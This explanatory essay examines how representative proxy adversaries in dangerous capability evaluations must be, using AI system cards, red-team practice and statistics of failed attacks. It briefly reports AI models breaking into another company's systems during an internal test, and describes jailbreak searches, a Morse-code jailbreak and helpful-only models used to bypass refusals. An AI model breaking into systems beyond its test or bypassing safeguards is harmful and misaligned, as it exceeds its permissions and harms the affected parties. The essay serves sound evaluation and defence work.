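# Proxy adversaries in dangerous capability evaluations: how representative must they be?

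## What is a proxy adversary, and what is its success or failure meant to show?

A proxy adversary is a person, team or AI system that plays the attacker in a test. In AI safety, these tests are mostly dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful or help someone else do it. For example, an evaluator might give a model a copy of a company network and see whether it can take the network over. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run these evaluations before a model is released. They cannot hire the attackers they worry about, so they use security engineers, biologists, volunteers and automated programs as stand-ins. A stand-in differs from a criminal gang or an intelligence service in skill, time, money, tools and access to the model, so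 any conclusion about real attackers depends partly on how the two compare.

### A failed attack and a released model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied a new family of models in July, describes one such test. A model can reach Critical, the top level on OpenAI's scale of cyber abilities, by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI tested its strongest new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on widely used software, including browsers. The model had the source code, a large amount of computation, and a harness (a program that passes tasks to the model and runs its commands) that kept many lines of investigation going at once for days. Sol found memory flaws and in some cases gained partial control over a target program, but it never built a complete working attack. OpenAI treated that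 failure as evidence against a Critical rating and released the model with expanded protections.

It is unclear what this result shows about a criminal group, because some differences favor the group and others favor OpenAI's stand-in. The group might have a year rather than a few days, its members could add their own ideas when the model got stuck, and they could pick easier targets than a current browser. But they would first have to get around the model's protections, and they probably could not match OpenAI's computing power. The Critical level also concerns a model working alone, while a gang is a team of people working with a model. OpenAI conceded part of this in its announcement, which said that Sol had produced no full attack on Chromium or Firefox "under the conditions tested" and that thresholds of this kind cannot cover every way in which people might use a model or combine it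 with other tools.

Because the group plans over a year, it could also wait and switch to a newer model. Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, came eight weeks later, and OpenAI rated it Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some production defenses, and took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra's success does not make the July verdict on Sol a mistake, because Astra is a stronger model.

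### The basic terms

A *threat actor* is a class of real attacker with typical skills, money, time, tools and aims, such as a ransomware gang with six good programmers or a state weapons laboratory. A *threat model* is an explicit account of who attacks, by what route, and what harm follows. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of developers with no security background who use an AI model to build automated attack tools.

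The choice of threat model determines much of an evaluation's design. Gekker and colleagues imagine an official who worries about software developers attacking the critical infrastructure plant where they work. Because these insiders already know the plant, it is worth testing whether they can move from one machine to the next inside its network, but not whether they can scout it from outside. The last step before building a test is to set the threshold at which the capability becomes dangerous. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on this threshold during the design rather than argue about it once the results are in.

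*Elicitation* means getting the best performance out of a model, for instance by giving it security tools and sixteen tries at a problem instead of one. An attacker may do this better than the evaluator did. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance the evaluator got and the performance someone else could get.

*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit users' access to a model's harmful capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, runs with classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. Evaluators commonly turn some safeguards off to measure capability, then test the safeguards separately. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, general-purpose methods of getting a model past its restrictions. A failure in that kind of search is evidence about the model's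 safeguards, whereas Sol's failure against the browsers was evidence about its capabilities.

*Uplift* is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the best alternative already available. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The essay compares the resources an actor already has, such as money, staff, materials or expertise, to rungs on a ladder. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds little for a person with no centrifuges but may help a state that has them. Many published tests don't measure uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could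 do with ordinary tools such as web search, so readers can't tell whether the model's output would have helped anyone.

### Who plays the attacker

Expert teams are the most familiar proxy adversaries. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, that CAISI's specialists probed the model and switched to a version with reduced refusals whenever the standard one declined to help. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, spent about a week examining two early versions of GPT-5.5, from April 2 to April 9, 2026. Specialists like these know more than most attackers but may have less time.

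Researchers use volunteers to stand in for novices. They give some volunteers a model and the rest only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets. Results can depend heavily on the task. CSIS contrasts the large effect on written protocols with a laboratory trial of 153 participants, which found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed a multistage procedure.

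In much of the cyber testing, the attacker is the model itself, running as an automated agent in a harness. The evaluator sets its *token budget*, the maximum amount of text (measured in word fragments, or tokens) that it may read and write in one attempt. AISI built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to conquer and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens, and Sol later completed it in seven of ten. AISI observed that GPT-5.5's performance kept improving up to the token limit, and advised OpenAI that higher limits would give better results.

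Evaluators also modify the model. A *helpful-only model* is a version that developers train to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. It represents the model as used by someone who has already bypassed its refusals. Evaluators can also fine-tune this version, training it further on the dangerous task itself. Removing refusals does not reliably produce a stronger proxy, however. OpenAI found that ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version 0.35 at predicting how mutations change a protein's function, while the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and ordinary Astra 0.42 at predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells. Differences this small may be noise, but they are a reason to test both versions.

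Lastly, one model can stand in for another. OpenAI generally treats the safety results of GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with extra computation running in parallel, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computation could change the risk. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI applied Sol's failure against hardened software to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they had done worse than Sol on easier tests. Inferring from a stronger model's failure to a weaker model's is safer than inferring from weaker to stronger, provided the weaker model has no special strengths that the easier tests missed.

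### How "red team" lost its enemy

People in the field use "red team" for several of these stand-ins, but the term used to be narrower, with the red side representing a named country or an intruder with a target. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red was the Soviet Union. Armies also keep live units, known as opposing forces, that play the enemy in training. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, with teams that attacked classified systems as an intruder would, and in the 1990s "tiger teams" did similar work for other organizations.

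In AI, "red teaming" often doesn't mean imitating an adversary. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the current usage as "fuzzier", drawing on a December 2024 workshop. To many people, an AI red team is a group of testers who try to make a model produce unwanted outputs, and some use the term interchangeably with capability elicitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, a definition that doesn't mention an attacker. Automated methods have broadened the term further, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes them as blurring the line between red teaming and ordinary safety benchmarks.

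"The red team failed" can mean that specialists with a state's methods could not complete an attack, or that contractors tried for an afternoon and did not get a forbidden answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the team's makeup, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the result considerably. Readers therefore learn very little from a team's failure unless they know who was on the team and whom it represented.

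### From a test to a claim about the world

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, divides the reasoning behind a capability evaluation into four steps. Sol's test fits these steps fairly well.

1. Choose a measure of risk. OpenAI used its definition of Critical, which is a yes-or-no measure; a count of successful intrusions per month would be another.
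2. Build a proxy task that resembles the real harm or contains easier parts of it. OpenAI's was to find and exploit flaws in a set of hardened programs under laboratory conditions.
3. Elicit the model's best performance on that task. Here the proxy adversary comes in: the harness, the computation, and whoever supervised and redirected the campaigns.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy task to the original measure. OpenAI went from "no complete attack on these programs" to "below Critical", and from Sol to its two smaller siblings.

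Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound, a score that the model will not exceed in the real world. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) instead treats evaluation results as lower bounds, because attackers outside the laboratory may find approaches that the evaluators never tried. Both views can be right, because what a proxy adversary achieves with a model is a lower bound on what the model can do on that task. Treating the result as an upper bound also requires a separate argument, not based on the score alone, that no relevant attacker would do better.

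Real events occasionally provide a check on the last step. Twelve days after the Sol card appeared, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during an internal test. OpenAI took this to imply that such capabilities carry over to real settings.

### Two substitutions

The proxy task replaces the crime with an exercise. The proxy adversary replaces the criminal with a tester. It is easy to run the two together, since a single score comes out at the end, but either can fail while the other holds. Write S(a, t) for the chance that adversary *a*, with the model's help, succeeds at task *t*. Evaluators observe S(tester, exercise) and want to know S(criminal, crime). The error is the difference between them, and it splits into two parts:

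S(criminal, crime) − S(tester, exercise) = [S(criminal, crime) − S(tester, crime)] + [S(tester, crime) − S(tester, exercise)]

The first bracket is the error from the adversary, and it compares different people on the same task. The second compares the same people on different tasks, which gives the error from the task. If the tester is weaker than the criminal, the first bracket is positive. If the exercise is also easier than the crime, the second is negative, and the two errors may cancel by luck without anyone noticing.

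Gekker and colleagues describe a task that gives unreliable results no matter who attempts it. Evaluators want to know whether a model can discover new flaws in software, so they give it code that contains a flaw. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may reproduce the solution from memory. If it was not, the model may still look the solution up online. If the evaluators cut the internet connection, the test no longer resembles the situation of a real attacker, who has one. A problem similar to the first occurred with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of exercises built from known browser-engine flaws. In one exercise, the model could not exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that to get in. OpenAI warned that contamination of this sort may have inflated the score, which a better tester would not have prevented.

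The token cap on GPT-5.5 is the reverse case. AISI's tasks stayed the same, but a tester with a larger budget would have had more success on them. OpenAI's browser test of Astra also limited the adversary on purpose. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research, both of which OpenAI says people normally do when doing this work with AI agents. The restriction suits a test of whether Astra can work alone, but it makes the adversary too weak to stand in for a skilled team using Astra, however realistic the browser is.

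Published results often don't let readers tell the two errors apart. Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested Astra and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's own test produced working attacks on a hardened browser and an operating-system kernel. OpenAI's stand-in had web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working under a main one), while Irregular's worked without the public internet. The targets also differed, so the difference in results could come from the adversary, the task or both. Redwood Research proposes reducing the adversary's share of the error with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as whoever it replaces, but this would not fix any fault in the task.

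## Must the stand-in resemble the real attacker, or only be at least as strong?

How closely the stand-in must resemble the real attacker depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Suppose ten security engineers use an AI model to break into a copy of a hospital's network over two weeks. The evaluator can conclude that a criminal gang could do the same only if the engineers had no relevant advantage over the gang. If the engineers had a helpful-only model and a map of the network, they have shown only what people with those advantages can do, and the gang may not have them.

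Suppose instead that the engineers fail, and the evaluator wants to conclude that gangs of this kind cannot take over the network. The map undermined the conclusion that gangs can do this, but it supports this one, because a failure despite an extra advantage is more convincing. The engineers don't have to resemble the gang, but they must be at least as strong as every gang in the class in everything that affects success.

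A health ministry setting its security budget instead needs to estimate how much damage attackers will probably do next year. A stand-in stronger than the real attackers would make the estimate too high, and a weaker one would make it too low. The ministry needs a representative adversary that performs like the people who will really try, including those who give up quickly. It also needs to know how many of them there are. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this standard to trials with human participants, who should match real attackers in determination as well as skill.

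An evaluation can mix the two kinds of stand-in. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for estimating the harm that would be done with a model by novices, whom it defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered for the hours spent. A mathematical model combines these records with estimates of how long novices would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed. The requests have to be representative of what novices would ask, but the testers have to be more competent on average than novices, competitively resourced and well motivated. The result is a cautious ceiling on expected harm rather than a best guess. This ceiling could still be too low if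 a few exceptional novices account for most of the danger, because testers who are more capable than the average novice may be less capable than the best ones.

### A hundred contractors for a few terrorists

Redwood Research's post on capability elicitation discusses the conclusion that attackers cannot succeed. It uses the term *human-bounding elicitation* for putting an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building software around it. The bounding adversary is usually a red team, and Redwood Research judges whether the team is strong enough by comparing its labor and skills with those of the attackers. In its example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors outnumber the likely combined pool of such terrorists, and each is probably more skilled.

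The stand-in should be compared with the whole pool of attackers. Suppose 50 terrorists each have a 2% chance of success and work independently. Any one of them will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A stand-in only as strong as a single terrorist can bound the 2% chance of individual success, but not the 64% chance that worries the developer.

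Labor and skills may be too short a list, though. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes attackers by six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the harmful subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Many attackers are "jagged", meaning strong on some attributes and weak on others. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalized researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000 and uses AI only through consumer interfaces. But the researcher can use a shared university laboratory and has spent months on the plan. A hundred contractors hired for their talent at jailbreaking would easily beat the researcher at getting answers out of a model. But if they know little microbiology and leave after three weeks, their results don't set an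 upper limit on what the researcher could do with those answers.

### The dominance argument

Redwood's comparison is an informal version of a dominance argument. Describe an adversary *a* by a list of resources, a₁ to aₖ, and write S(a, t) as before for the chance that *a* succeeds at task *t* with the model's help. Assume that S never falls when one resource rises and the others stay the same. Then:

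If pᵢ ≥ aᵢ for every resource i, then S(p, t) ≥ S(a, t).

To see why, start with the attacker *a* and raise its resources one at a time until they equal those of the stand-in *p*. No step lowers the chance of success, so *p* does at least as well as *a*. If *p* has at least as much of everything as each attacker in a class, an upper limit on S(p, t) is an upper limit for every one of them. (Showing that S(p, t) is low takes more than a few failed attempts, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how the evidence depends on the rarity of the harm.)

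The table gives invented figures for a criminal gang and two teams that might stand in for it.

| Resource | Gang | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, out of 10 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| People | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Time | 26 weeks | 30 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Computation | $50,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Model access | Public version | Public and helpful-only versions | Public and helpful-only versions |

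Team A has more of every resource in the table than the gang, so if Team A's chance of success is 1%, the gang's is at most 1% on the same task. This argument is attractive because the evaluator doesn't need to know how much each resource matters or how the resources combine.

Team B has the best engineers, but only two weeks. Suppose each week of one person's work has an independent chance *q* of finding a way in, so the chance of success after *n* person-weeks is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The gang has 6 × 26 = 156 person-weeks. If its *q* is 0.2%, it succeeds about 27% of the time. Team B has 20 person-weeks. If its better skill, computation and access raise *q* to 0.5%, it succeeds only about 10% of the time, so its result would badly understate the danger. If they raise *q* to 2%, it succeeds about 33% of the time, which is an upper bound on the gang's chance of success.

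The dominance assumption, that more resources never hurt, holds in both cases, so it cannot show which one is real. Team B would have to be nearly eight times as productive per week as the gang to match it. An evaluator who offers Team B as a bound is assuming a rate at which skill can substitute for time, and needs evidence for that rate.

The assumption can also fail, because a stand-in with better access could score lower. OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra did slightly worse than the ordinary one on a protein test. The remedy is to give the stand-in both versions and let it use whichever works better, as Team A can. Similarly, extra people don't weaken a team that can leave them idle. But the stand-in must be free to choose which resources it uses. OpenAI's experts could not offer Astra ideas during the browser test, so their knowledge should not count among that stand-in's resources.

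The argument also doesn't cover resources that nobody put on the list, and persistence is easy to forget. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview was set to attack a weakened version of AES, a very widely used encryption method. The first runs ended with messages saying that the problem was too hard. A researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think it impossible, and that they need "a good amount of prompting". Claude then rewrote the harness so that its agents would look for new ideas. After a few more messages and about a billion tokens of output, it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The model and its tools were available from the start, so an evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure even though the stand-in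 was very well equipped.

Some resources are hard for a tester to obtain. A gang can buy stolen accounts, for example. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers use expert judgment to account for methods that testers cannot legally try. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities that it can use to fine-tune a model. They recommend setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin for such advantages. This helps if the margin is larger than the advantage, but outsiders can only guess how large the advantage is.

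Some evaluators claim bounds for named classes of attacker. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing the dangerous capabilities of language models, takes prompts from expert-written benchmarks and escalates them with an automated procedure. It claims to give a conservative upper bound on the uplift to a non-expert who has structured red-team templates. The design plausibly covers the non-expert's skill at prompting, but it doesn't obviously cover months of persistence. Also, a stand-in at least as strong as the attacker bounds the attacker's success but not the uplift, because a strong stand-in may gain less from the model than a weak attacker would.

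### Do evaluators have to beat everyone?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluators must be better than attackers at drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities. Evaluators testing for misuse assume that a model adds no risk if they cannot use it to exploit any route to harm. That assumption is safe only if they find every route that an attacker could find. To do so, they may need advantages that attackers lack, such as a model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune it. Attackers have nearly the same advantages if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer publishes them. The paper concludes that evaluators could meet this standard in principle, but that current evaluations do not.

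The obvious reply is that evaluators only need a bound for a named class of attacker, and Goemans and colleagues build their argument this way. Their example claim is that a model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. Limited elicitation may be enough for a claim about unsophisticated attackers, while a claim about sophisticated ones calls for the best methods available. The 2024 paper accepts much of this, saying that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs and that for misuse they need only consider what humans can elicit from a model, not everything the model could ever do.

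The reply seems right for amateurs, provided the evaluator describes them precisely enough to compare a red team with them. One of the developers' policies that Zhang surveyed, from the company Magic, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computation. An evaluator can check a red team against that description, but not against "well-resourced", a common label in other policies. Under Microsoft's policy, testers' resources should extend to those available to the actors in each threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this part of the policy 75% and called for more detail on those resources.

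The reply works much less well for states. Even a well-supported bound on lone wolves does not cover them. States' greatest capabilities are classified, so evaluators cannot fill in the attacker's column of the table or show that the values in their own column are higher. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

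The 2024 paper suggests that as long as models don't significantly exceed human abilities, a state may find it easier to do the work itself than to spend heavily on eliciting it from a model. This is less reassuring now, because the paper also predicted that states would make that investment once models offered new capabilities or large savings, and Anthropic describes Claude's cryptographic research as being at the level of top experts.

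### How a bound expires

Even a sound bound can become outdated, because attackers go on acquiring tools after the test while the stand-in's result stays the same. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could produce a bounding adversary for the entire machine-learning research community, whose methods might make a published model much more dangerous over time. It proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of short periods in which conditions are roughly fixed, and repeating the test as they change. The contractors can read the same new research as the terrorists, so they should stay ahead. Repeating the test works only while the model stays on the developer's secure servers, where the developer can still restrict it if a new test goes badly.

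How often to repeat the test depends on the margin and on how quickly the developer can respond. Suppose the testers used eight times as much computation as any attacker in the class could use, and better public methods double the value of the attackers' computation every four months. Attackers catch up after three doublings, or twelve months. If the developer needs a month to strengthen the safeguards, it has to discover the problem by month eleven. *Safety Cases* (2024) includes a similar condition in its standard argument from inability, requiring that the model remain incapable throughout deployment, even if it learns or someone modifies it. Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working after release and look for new jailbreaks on black markets and social media, as real users would. In their proposal, the developer forecasts risk a month ahead and corrects problems within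 that month, a period they chose arbitrarily.

A schedule like this assumes fairly steady progress, but progress can also come in a jump. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for checking that a message is authentic. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. Cryptographers who review such a scheme are proxy adversaries, since they try to break it before real attackers have a reason to. They trust it more as it survives more attacks. On May 14, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the schemes that advanced. On July 28, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, which had withstood two years of expert review. Mythos Preview had taken about 60 hours and $100,000 to find the attack.

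HAWK hides a highly structured lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, called a nontrivial automorphism, could use it against the scheme, but nobody had shown that one could be found in practice. *Hawk*, a NIST conference talk by one of the scheme's designers (Pulles, 2025), had covered how automorphisms weaken the key. Mythos found a usable one. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker can then recover a key by repeatedly finding the shortest vector in a lattice, a standard problem, in about half the original dimension. For the small version HAWK-256, the expected work fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore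 the lost security but sacrifice the efficiency that was HAWK's main selling point. The team withdrew the scheme, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.

The reviewers had far more expertise and time than the person who ran the attack, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices and mostly gave advice on project management. But the reviewers lacked a large supply of cheap mathematical labor. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), observes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a much more thorough application of known tools, and that too few people had studied problems of this kind for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remained. The dominance argument no longer held because attackers had gained a resource that the reviewers never had, so the reviewers' failure did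 not bound what attackers could do.

AI may not be the only reason the attack was found when it was. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on an attack with Pulles, thought in retrospect that only one modest step had been missing. A human reached similar results later that week, possibly helped by knowing that an attack existed. Another NIST candidate, SIKE, was broken completely in an earlier attack that took an hour on a laptop. It is also unclear which real attackers could have done what Mythos did. Many criminal groups could raise $100,000, but Anthropic had not released the model to the public.

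Repeated testing can also strengthen a bound. *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic published four more papers on lattices on November 30, 2026. One gives a quantum algorithm against some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST finalized in 2024. The other three increased the company's confidence in cryptography that uses less structured lattices. Anthropic tried and failed to turn the algorithm into a practical attack on the standards. A group of 21 cryptographers assessed the work and found that the new attack would need far more computation than the best known attacks. Running it against even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The cryptographers advised organizations to continue adopting the standards, but they expect the attack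 to improve and don't yet know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break.

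## How much does it prove when the stand-in fails?

A stand-in puts a useful limit on an attacker's chance of success only if the stand-in's own chance is low, and evaluators usually have to infer that from a handful of failures. The stand-in team may have failed because the model is harmless, or because the team was unlucky or not very good. Kaur gives a formula for how much the failures should change an evaluator's beliefs.

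Take two hypotheses: the model is dangerous, or its risk is acceptable. A campaign is one complete attempt by the stand-in, from a fresh start until it succeeds or runs out of budget. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the model is not. When n independent campaigns all fail, the evaluator should multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by

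[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The likelihood ratio measures how much n failures prove. It is the chance of n failures with a dangerous model divided by the chance of n failures with an acceptable one. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds that the model is dangerous unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so an evaluator who began at 50% should lower the chance of danger to 10%. Kaur expresses this in bits, where each bit halves the odds, so one ninth is 3.17 bits. If q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, one failure multiplies the odds by only two thirds, and five failures together provide only 2.92 bits. The two procedures succeed equally often against dangerous models, but five failures of the second are weaker evidence than one failure of the first. Five failures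 in a row would also have a probability of only about 1 in 13,000 even if the model is acceptable, so a sensible evaluator would first check whether the harness was broken.

Strong stand-ins could have a high q₀. Expert engineers may be skilled enough to break into a network whatever model they have, so their failure is little evidence about whether the model adds danger.

How small the ratio has to be depends on the stakes. If a regulator thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds, the ratio has to fall to 0.01. Three failures of the first procedure are enough. A fixed list of prompts is much less efficient when harm is rare. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable model to half that share, the regulator needs 9,204 clean answers. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful prompts,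 would give 0.38 bits. If the dangerous model's rate is 1%, and the acceptable model's is still half that, 915 clean answers are enough, and a clean run on AdvBench gives 3.78 bits, more than one failure of the discriminating campaign. Even a run with one harmful answer would then be evidence of safety, since a dangerous model should produce about five.

Researchers disagree about what a failed capability test shows. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's view that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Each view suits a different kind of test. If nearly every dangerous model would pass a basic virology quiz (q₁ = 0.99) and half of the acceptable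 ones would too, a failing score cuts the odds that a model is dangerous fifty-fold. But one system gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. A red team that never tried Morse code had no chance of finding that flaw (q₁ = 0).

### Why a hundred prompts can be one trial

The n in the formula is the number of campaigns. Multiplying the same factor n times makes sense only if the trials are independent, and prompts within a campaign are not. An expert who sends a hundred prompts chooses each one in light of the previous answers, and if the expert starts with a mistaken idea of the model's weak point, all hundred may fail for the same reason. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report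 on AI coding agents, applies the same rule to its security tests, where an adaptive attack of several passes is a single trial with a fixed budget.

Counting prompts instead of campaigns can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 for a whole campaign, an evaluator who sets n to 100 because the campaign used 100 prompts will report 317 bits instead of 3.17.

Fixed lists of prompts have a milder version of the problem, because many of the prompts share templates. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts, though Kaur calls this an approximation.

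Campaigns can be correlated too, for example if one team runs them all with the same harness. When every campaign fails, the results look the same whether the campaigns were independent or shared a fault. If every group of trials had the same outcome, software that estimates uncertainty by resampling the results will return an interval of zero width. *Cortex* warns that this is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

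### Ten clean campaigns and a hundred attackers

Doctors have the same problem when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. Kaur credits the central result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in medical journals to 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their keyhole operations. If the true risk is p, the chance of n clean operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is therefore

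p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n above 30, this is close to 3/n, the "rule of three". None of the published series examined had a major vascular injury that caused death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the records were still compatible with a risk of 0.4% to 12%.

If the stand-in fails in all ten campaigns, the upper bound on its chance of success per campaign is 26%. The true rate may be much lower, but even a low rate can make at least one success likely when there are many attackers, as in the earlier example of 50 terrorists. If each of 100 independent attackers has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. At the same 1% rate, there is a 90% chance that all ten test campaigns fail.

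Testers need 299 campaigns without a success to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, and a rate just under 1% still gives 100 attackers about a 63% chance of at least one success. If all n campaigns fail and K attackers are no better than the testers, the 95% upper bound on the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is 1 − 0.05^(K/n). The table applies this formula to 100 attackers.

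| Clean campaigns | Upper bound for one attacker | Upper bound for at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

Getting the last column down to 5% takes about 58 clean campaigns per attacker. An evaluator might manage that with short automated runs, but could hardly do it with human teams that need two weeks per campaign.

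The 63% also assumes that the attackers succeed or fail independently. Suppose one network in a hundred is open to every attacker and the other 99 are open to none. Each attacker still has a 1% chance against a network picked at random, but if all 100 attack the same one, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 1%. The evaluator then learns much less from the test, because ten campaigns against one network all give the same result.

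The upper bounds in the table are the worst cases that the data leave open, not forecasts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds may backfire in later calculations, and recommends stating what one believed before the test and updating it with the results. Suppose an evaluator initially thought that the success rate was about 1% on average (a Beta(1, 99) distribution). The evaluator's estimate of the chance of at least one success among 100 attackers would fall from 50% to 48% after ten clean campaigns. If a colleague initially thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, that colleague's estimate would fall from 99% to 90%. Both updated forecasts are more sensible than "over 99.9%", but they depend far more on the starting assumptions than on the ten campaigns.

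### Positive controls

An evaluator can measure q₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. If the stand-in runs the same kind of campaign with that model, the stand-in's success rate estimates q₁. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the rate. Without it, nobody can judge how much a null result proves. When no suitable model exists, researchers can create one by planting a hidden capability in a model.

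*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) gives an idea of how much q₁ can vary. It describes 400 runs in which AI models attacked a target with known vulnerabilities, so the target is the control. The share of runs that ended in full exploitation ranged from 25% for a Qwen model to 85% for Gemini Flash-Lite. If neither model could ever break into a secure target, one failure by Gemini would multiply the odds that a target is vulnerable by 0.15, and one by Qwen would multiply them by 0.75. It would take seven failures by Qwen to provide as much evidence as one by Gemini. The control also exposed a fault in the program running the attacks. It didn't retry after "overloaded" errors, so Claude's 61% success rate understates what Claude could do.

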